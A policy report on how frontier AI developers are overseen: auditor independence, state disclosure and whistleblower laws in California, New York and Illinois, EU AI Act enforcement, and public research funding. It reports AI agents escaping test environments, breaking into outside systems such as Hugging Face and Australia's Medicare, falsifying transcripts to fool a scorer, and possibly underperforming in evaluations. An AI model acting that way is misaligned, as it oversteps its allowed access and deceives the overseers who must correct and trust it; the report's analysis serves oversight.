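Who chooses the auditor therefore matters as much as who provides the money. In Gujarat, India, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system for auditing industrial pollution. Under the usual rules, each plant chose and paid its auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and re-measured some of the results. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

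The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much the common fund achieved by itself. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than a company's safety practices. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors behave differently when the company can neither choose them nor withhold their pay.

A levy would fit this system well. If each of the six signatories of the Accord paid $12 million a year, the fund would receive $72 million, about as much as METR raised in its record six months. These companies could easily afford it, and a developer that disliked an auditor's findings could not reduce that auditor's fee. Assigning auditors at random would be harder, because few evaluators have the skills or security to inspect a frontier developer. A supervisor could instead choose from a short list, rotate the firms and publish its reasons.

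Public money would free evaluators from relying on companies and donors, and would suit work that needs classified information. It would also make them dependent on politicians, who told CAISI to stop publishing. A compulsory levy with a budget set several years in advance would protect them better, but would require a law. The signatories could start a voluntary fund now and let an independent board appoint the evaluators, though a company that disliked the board's choice could stop paying and refuse the evaluator access.

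## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic and OpenAI give evaluators access under agreements that the companies could decline to renew, but state laws require frontier developers to publish some information about the risks of their models and to send other information to the state in confidence. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Two more laws take effect on 1 January 2027: New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois' SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

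None of these laws lets a state block a model's release, and legislators dropped several stronger provisions. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that early proposals in California included a "kill switch" and outside audits. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

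### What the laws require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later training, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The laws deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws do not cover discrimination or most consumer harms.

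A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

A company must publish the report by the time it deploys the model. A delay like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now usually be illegal in California. But giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company that called its first version experimental might still argue that the report was not yet due.

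| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published | Framework; report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Sent only to the state | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same |
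| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines or has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after it has reason to believe so |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
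| Public list of developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| First annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, and only large developers are subject to them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these laws set no fine for failing to do so. Even a $3 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, which would probably worry more about the publicity of a state lawsuit.

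### Summaries of risk from internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This duty doesn't depend on a release, so it covers research models that a company never plans to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if their training passed the computing threshold. It also applies even if the state doesn't know a model exists, which partly solves the jurisdiction problem Kwon and Casper identified.

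On the default schedule, OpenAI would have had to send California two summaries before the July attack. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot find out whether either one mentioned the agents that reached the internet in May.

The duty is weaker than it first appears, because it covers "any assessment" but does not itself require a company to make one. That obligation comes indirectly from the framework, in which the company must describe how it assesses risks from internal use. A company that commits in its framework to one assessment a year could have nothing to summarise for the other three quarters. The laws also do not list what a summary must contain, and Charnock and colleagues propose such a list.

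California lets a developer replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by notifying the state in writing. New York's office must agree to any change, and the Illinois agency apparently must too.

New York's version is the best of the three for other reasons too. Its office can write rules that require more reporting, so it could specify what a summary must contain without new legislation. It can also share summaries with other government bodies, so an official who could not judge a claim about hacking ability could ask CAISI. The sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. No state's law gives officials an express right to see the full assessment behind a summary.

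### Redacting trade secrets

In all three states, a developer may remove information from the documents it publishes if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Trade secrecy is the broadest ground for redaction, because almost any unpublished detail of how a company trains its models could have commercial value. No official has to approve a redaction, and the laws give outsiders no procedure for challenging one. The main safeguard is that the company has to keep an unredacted copy, which an attorney general who suspected it of removing an embarrassing finding could demand in an investigation or a lawsuit.

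The redaction rules apply only to published documents, so a company can leave a fact out of its confidential summary without marking the gap, provided the summary is not materially misleading. All three laws prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuse those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe their information shows a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

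A company may not punish employees for such a report or use a contract to prevent one. Large developers must also set up an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every quarter, they must share each report with officers and directors, except those accused in it.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

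Tomek Korbak was one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. SB 53 would not protect his conversations with METR, because METR is not on the law's list of permitted recipients. The law might protect his warning about monitoring if he was a covered employee, gave the warning to a manager and could meet the law's test of danger. If he showed that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling sensitive information.

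An engineer with no responsibility for safety is not a covered employee, even though they might be the first to see a model misbehave. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who aren't covered if they report violations of the law, but it is less helpful to those who report a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

Illinois uses almost the same list of recipients and adds its emergency agency. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The amendment does not name permitted recipients, so an employee could argue that it covers a disclosure to an outside evaluator or a journalist. But Illinois left out California's special burden of proof. Its AI law also gives individuals no right to sue, so employees would have to rely on the Whistleblower Act.

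The final RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protection that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Illinois requires audits and California regulates auditors

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies SB 315 as the first American law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, risk reports and honest statements. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

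The auditor can read the unredacted versions of the company's published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials are therefore entitled only to a redacted report, while a private auditor hired by the company has seen the unredacted documents.

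As under the White House Accord, the company chooses its auditor and could pass the audit with a weak framework that it follows faithfully. But Illinois has gone well beyond the Accord by making the auditor's report public, requiring the auditor to describe any serious departure from the rules, and letting the attorney general use that description as evidence for a penalty.

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical skill, conflicts of interest and freedom from control by the company under review, and must also decide when to suspend or remove them.

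SB 813 makes hiring such an organisation voluntary but gives developers a mild incentive to do so. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm must treat an audit that followed the standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a new state commission, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

The other law sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers after that date without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards, but the official summary of the final law does not mention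 this ban. Without such a ban, an auditor could give a company a lenient audit and apply for a job there soon after.

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that supervising auditors would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the scheme.

The Illinois and California laws could work well together. Illinois requires audits but does not accredit auditors, so a developer could meet its duty there by hiring an organisation accredited by California, which does not itself require audits. But the Illinois requirement begins on the same day that California's accreditation criteria are due, so the first auditors will probably have no accreditation.

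### Would the Medicare access count as an incident?

OpenAI's AI gained access to Australia's Medicare system on 18 June 2026, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident that has four parts, and on the public facts this case fits none of them:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury. No report suggests that anyone obtained OpenAI's weights.
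- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The AI may have carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but nothing suggests harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury. No injury has been reported.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. There is no public evidence that the model hid its access to Medicare.

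OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to tell California about the access. The proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act would cover a case like this because it applies to attempts to gain unauthorised access to other systems.

Suppose OpenAI had discovered in August that the model had also deceived it in a way that met the last test. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September, and a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had made the discovery on 26 August or later. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, had it been in force, would have fallen no later than 3 September, so the report would have been late. None of the laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

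The Hugging Face attack comes closer to meeting the definition. Some of the agents falsified their transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and that this did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. Both positions are arguable. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because incident reports are confidential.

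### Enforcement so far

California's law is the only one in force. By 4 December 2026, no lawsuit or penalty under it had become public, and the state had not published any incident figures. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on disclosures by employees. Both reports will combine the cases and leave out names.

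Because so few companies are involved, the first reports may contain little more than a count of incidents. Even a count would be useful. If California reports no incidents for 2026, the year of the Hugging Face attack, either the definition of an incident is too narrow or companies are interpreting it very narrowly.

### Criticisms of the laws

The most serious weakness is that each company writes the standards it must meet. A vague framework is hard to violate, and since a company can be fined for breaking its own commitments, it has a reason to make fewer of them. A developer that had promised to pause training in certain conditions, as Anthropic once did, could also drop the promise and still comply with the law by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

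Defenders of the laws can reply that legislators don't yet know enough to write good technical standards, and that a company's promise is worth more when an attorney general can enforce it. This is a fair defence of the laws as a first step, but it weakens with time because they contain no schedule for replacing company standards with public ones.

The states also have little expertise in frontier AI. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and none of the three bodies that receive the disclosures was set up to test models. This objection is weakest for New York, whose Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers and since 2017 has required them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Large developers will pay for the department's new AI office through compulsory charges. Illinois will also charge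 them, but California's SB 53 contains no such levy.

Another problem is that the state depends on developers to identify themselves, since only the developer knows for certain how much computing power it used. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement and will fine those that fail to file $1,000 a day. The statement covers a company's owners, offices and contacts, but the laws do not require it to list models, which are much harder for outsiders to identify than the companies. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to its state law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

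The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A start-up with billions of dollars in investment but no product would have almost no revenue, so it could train a frontier model, use it only internally and owe the state no summaries.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three states use the same core template, and Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer can publish one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. This weakens companies' complaint about having to satisfy several states at once, but they will still have to file with three agencies, and the burden would grow if more states passed similar laws with different definitions.

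### Federal pressure on the state laws

Some Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration want to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so overriding these laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

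The pressure has not stopped states from passing AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In his office's statement, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, likewise called Washington "unable or unwilling" to act.

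All three laws also let a developer follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's, if the state has designated the federal rules as at least as strict. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also required independent audits. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer have any general legal duty in the United States to report on the models they use internally.

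## The European Union's power to demand information from AI companies

California, New York and Illinois mostly receive summaries that the companies write. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a developer's technical documents, test its models and fine it for refusing. The Act's rules for "general-purpose" models, a category that includes every frontier model, took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

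The rules bind any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. National regulators enforce most of the Act, but, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explained, only the Commission can enforce the part on general-purpose models. Its AI Office in Brussels handles that enforcement.

### What a developer has to prepare

Article 53 applies to every "provider", a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market. The provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model, what data and computing power it used, and the model's architecture and size.

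Providers must also inform the businesses that build products on their models and adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law. They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, according to the Commission's account quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). On the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the tenth of websites from which they copied the most, but not every book or article.

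Articles 51 and 55 add duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act has no revenue test, so it can cover a start-up without sales. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends.

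Providers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, and must assess and reduce the risks they pose. They must also protect the models and the hardware against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers run from a request for documents to a recall.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
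|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documentation, and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that can extend to source code | The documents were not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require changes, or make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | It can require new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
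| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Before requesting information from a company, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with it, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 91*. A scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes this panel as 60 independent experts. The panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model under Article 90, and the Office can appoint experts to test the model under Article 92. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89.

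The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. One with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, far more than the American state laws allow for a violation.

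The same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or refuses access to a model. Without that penalty, the easiest response to an awkward question would be not to answer. The Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

### How the Act treats trade secrets

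A provider can't refuse an Article 91 request merely because the answer contains a trade secret. The Act instead restricts what officials may do with the answer. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

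This is close to the division that Kolt and colleagues proposed, in which a secure authority sees more than the public. Businesses that build on a model get a more limited set of documents, which need not reveal trade secrets. The public gets the training-data summary and is entitled to a list of models with systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal analysis, adds that the AI Office may in some cases publicise action against a provider. Outsiders can also request documents under the EU's freedom of information rules, but these contain exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

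Confidentiality also makes it hard to judge the regulator. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Act had already made AI companies hand over information, but he would not give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the companies it had questioned. Some of them had failed to publish a training-data summary. Anyone can check whether a company has published one, so naming those companies would not have revealed a trade secret.

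### The Code of Practice

The duties in the Act are general, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to fulfil them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. About a thousand participants commented, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, and the companies also had separate workshops with the drafters. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

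The Code combines partnership with regulation. Companies helped to write it and may decline to sign it, but they can't opt out of the underlying legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it said went beyond the Act.

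A company that signs the Code has a recognised way to show that it complies. The Commission has said it will mainly check whether signatories follow the Code, and Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

The negotiations over the Code led to concessions. In March 2025 a *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy were "the core of the systemic risks" that providers must assess. The final Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other risks, including those to fundamental rights, the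 company first decides whether they are systemic. Kwon and Casper add that signatories set their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable.

The Code is stricter than the law itself on other points. Signatories must normally have outside evaluators test their most capable models, and they must report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

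### What the AI Office has asked since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them by 26 August.

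One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered how they protect their models, use external evaluators and monitor models once they are on the market. The other set was for training-data summaries and explanations of how companies comply with copyright law. It went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

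Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a recipient, because a company may legally decline to answer a "simple" request when the AI Office is supervising finished AI products. But according to Mondaq's analysis, a model provider that ignores one risks the full 3% fine.

Anthropic admitted at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But OpenAI filed no official report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that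 a Commission spokesman confirmed this, and adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The uncertainty comes from the Act's definition of a serious incident, which lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A break-in that causes none of these is hard to fit under this definition. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI, as a signatory, has a clearer duty to report one than Meta does. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

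Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying the article, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies more questions on 6 November.

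The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission is well placed to pursue these reports because it can demand architectural details that outside evaluators often can't see.

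Virkkunen said the companies had answered the first requests and reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that both companies' replies to the questions about incidents arrived on 24 November.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 4 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings, evaluation under Article 92 or fine against a model provider.

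A fine within four months would have been surprisingly quick, because a hearing has to come first. An evaluation is a fairer test of the Commission's resolve, since the Act allows one as soon as a company's answers are inadequate. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to "set the tone for years".

### Does the Act cover models that are still being tested?

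The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and most were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complain that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during that phase.

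The Commission rejects this. It says that providers of advanced models have duties "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Regnier told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The Act's wording partly supports both sides. Article 55 supports the Commission because it requires providers to reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But Kwon and Casper point out that the Act applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that builds its own model into a working AI system should be treated as having placed the model on the market, and models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules.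 A recital helps judges interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself.

Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the definition describes a planned trial of a product outside the laboratory. That hardly fits an agent that was supposed to stay inside a simulation.

The Commission has a simpler route in the Hugging Face case. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the attack began. If the release included Europe, the Commission could argue that OpenAI failed to control a model already on the market. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, so a court may have to decide.

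Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will receive less information about internal models than about those on the market. The Code requires a company to send a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. The detailed report must describe how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, but Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't specify what to disclose about this use. Companies also judge for themselves when a model has changed enough to need an updated report.

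The remedies are also weaker for internal models. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop a company from testing it in California, though the Commission could still demand safeguards or impose a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators spell out possible measures, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed a safety problem. Such a measure would address the danger better than a sales ban.

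Recent amendments may help the EU get information about finished products. According to the European Commission, they put the AI Office in charge of AI systems built on general-purpose models. Mondaq explains that the Office can inspect premises and interview people when the same company makes both the model and the product. It describes these powers only for AI systems, so they may not cover a research model that never became part of a product.

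### Burden, delays and a small staff

Developers would prefer to write more of the rules themselves. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September for industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight, because practices change so quickly. The Code already gives them much of this. A careful developer would keep most of the required information anyway, and the Commission presents central supervision by the AI Office as a way to spare companies from dealing with several national regulators. Smaller providers have more reason to complain, because they have fewer lawyers and face a maximum fine of €15 million however little they earn.

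Another complaint is that Europeans get new models late. In April 2026 Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. But Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos in other countries, so the delay is weak evidence that the AI Act slows releases.

KFGO reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while the Commission's talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The EU had to wait months to test Mythos after the American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that such a delay could happen again. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access under Article 92. But if the US government forbade Anthropic to give foreigners a model, the company could not obey both it and the Commission.

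The AI Office has about 125 staff, many of whom don't work on frontier models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Benifei and Pandit both say this is far too few. Touzet proposes concentrating on the few developers with the most capable models, which would make better use of a small staff than questioning every provider equally.

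In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building its own secure test environments. Until these are ready, the Commission may depend on outside experts or the developer's own equipment to evaluate models.

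Enforcement could also provoke the United States. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. The Commission has shown that it will fine a large American company despite that risk. But a case against OpenAI or Anthropic would be harder, because the Commission would rely on untested rules and would need their cooperation to examine their next models.

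## Public money for AI research outside the companies

The European Commission can demand a model's source code, but it needs experts who can understand the code, and many of them work for AI companies. Governments can fund AI research at universities and public laboratories so that some of the experts who check a developer's claims do not depend on a developer for income.

### Why officials need researchers

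Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its new model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, because the model failed every test. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have performed below its ability, or the testers may have given up too early. An official who has never worked with a large model would struggle to tell which. On this argument, a state cannot judge a company's confidential claims without people who could have produced the results themselves.

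People can inspect a technology they didn't build. Nuclear inspectors have not built reactors, and David Rein of METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring system without having built it. But some claims are about training, for example that a change to the training data stopped a model from deceiving its users. Checking that claim means training models with and without the change, which takes experience and a lot of computing power. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that people outside the frontier companies have a poor understanding of how better data, better training methods and larger models each contribute to new abilities.

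### Who has the computing power and the people

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues for independent research institutes on the grounds that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. Both figures appear to come from studies with a narrower scope than these claims.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorted a set of known AI supercomputers by owner and added up their performance. Companies' share of the total rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The study may understate the shift, because companies publish less about their machines. But it does not cover all AI computing, and public bodies can rent time on many of the private machines.

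The second figure probably comes from the Computing Research Association's survey of doctoral programmes in the United States and Canada, which Stanford University's AI Index popularised. In 2022 about 71% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry and 20% in universities, compared with about 41% each in 2011. The survey shows that universities now keep a much smaller share of the people they train. It doesn't show that 70% of new AI experts go to frontier developers, because "industry" includes banks and carmakers.

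### Three public programmes

| | US National AI Research Resource | US Genesis Mission | British computing and alignment grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | $35 million over five years, for coordination | More than $5 billion in commitments from federal agencies | £250 million for the first two supercomputers; £27 million for alignment research, including private money |
| Computing power | Borrowed from many providers | Lux, with more than 4,000 AI chips; far larger machines planned | Supercomputers ranked 15th and 117th in the world |
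| Who gets access | Researchers, teachers and students | Selected research teams; paying partners on Lux | Researchers, start-ups and public bodies |
| Who supplies it | Federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners | The Energy Department with AMD, Nvidia, Oracle and others | Universities, using commercial chips; Amazon Web Services for the grants |
| Status in early December 2026 | Moving from pilot to permanent programme | Awaiting a 2027 budget from Congress | Expanding, with demand starting to strain capacity |

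The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026). *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it had connected about 900 research teams and educators with computing, data and models by September, when the San Diego Supercomputer Center won a $35 million award to run a permanent operations centre. NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

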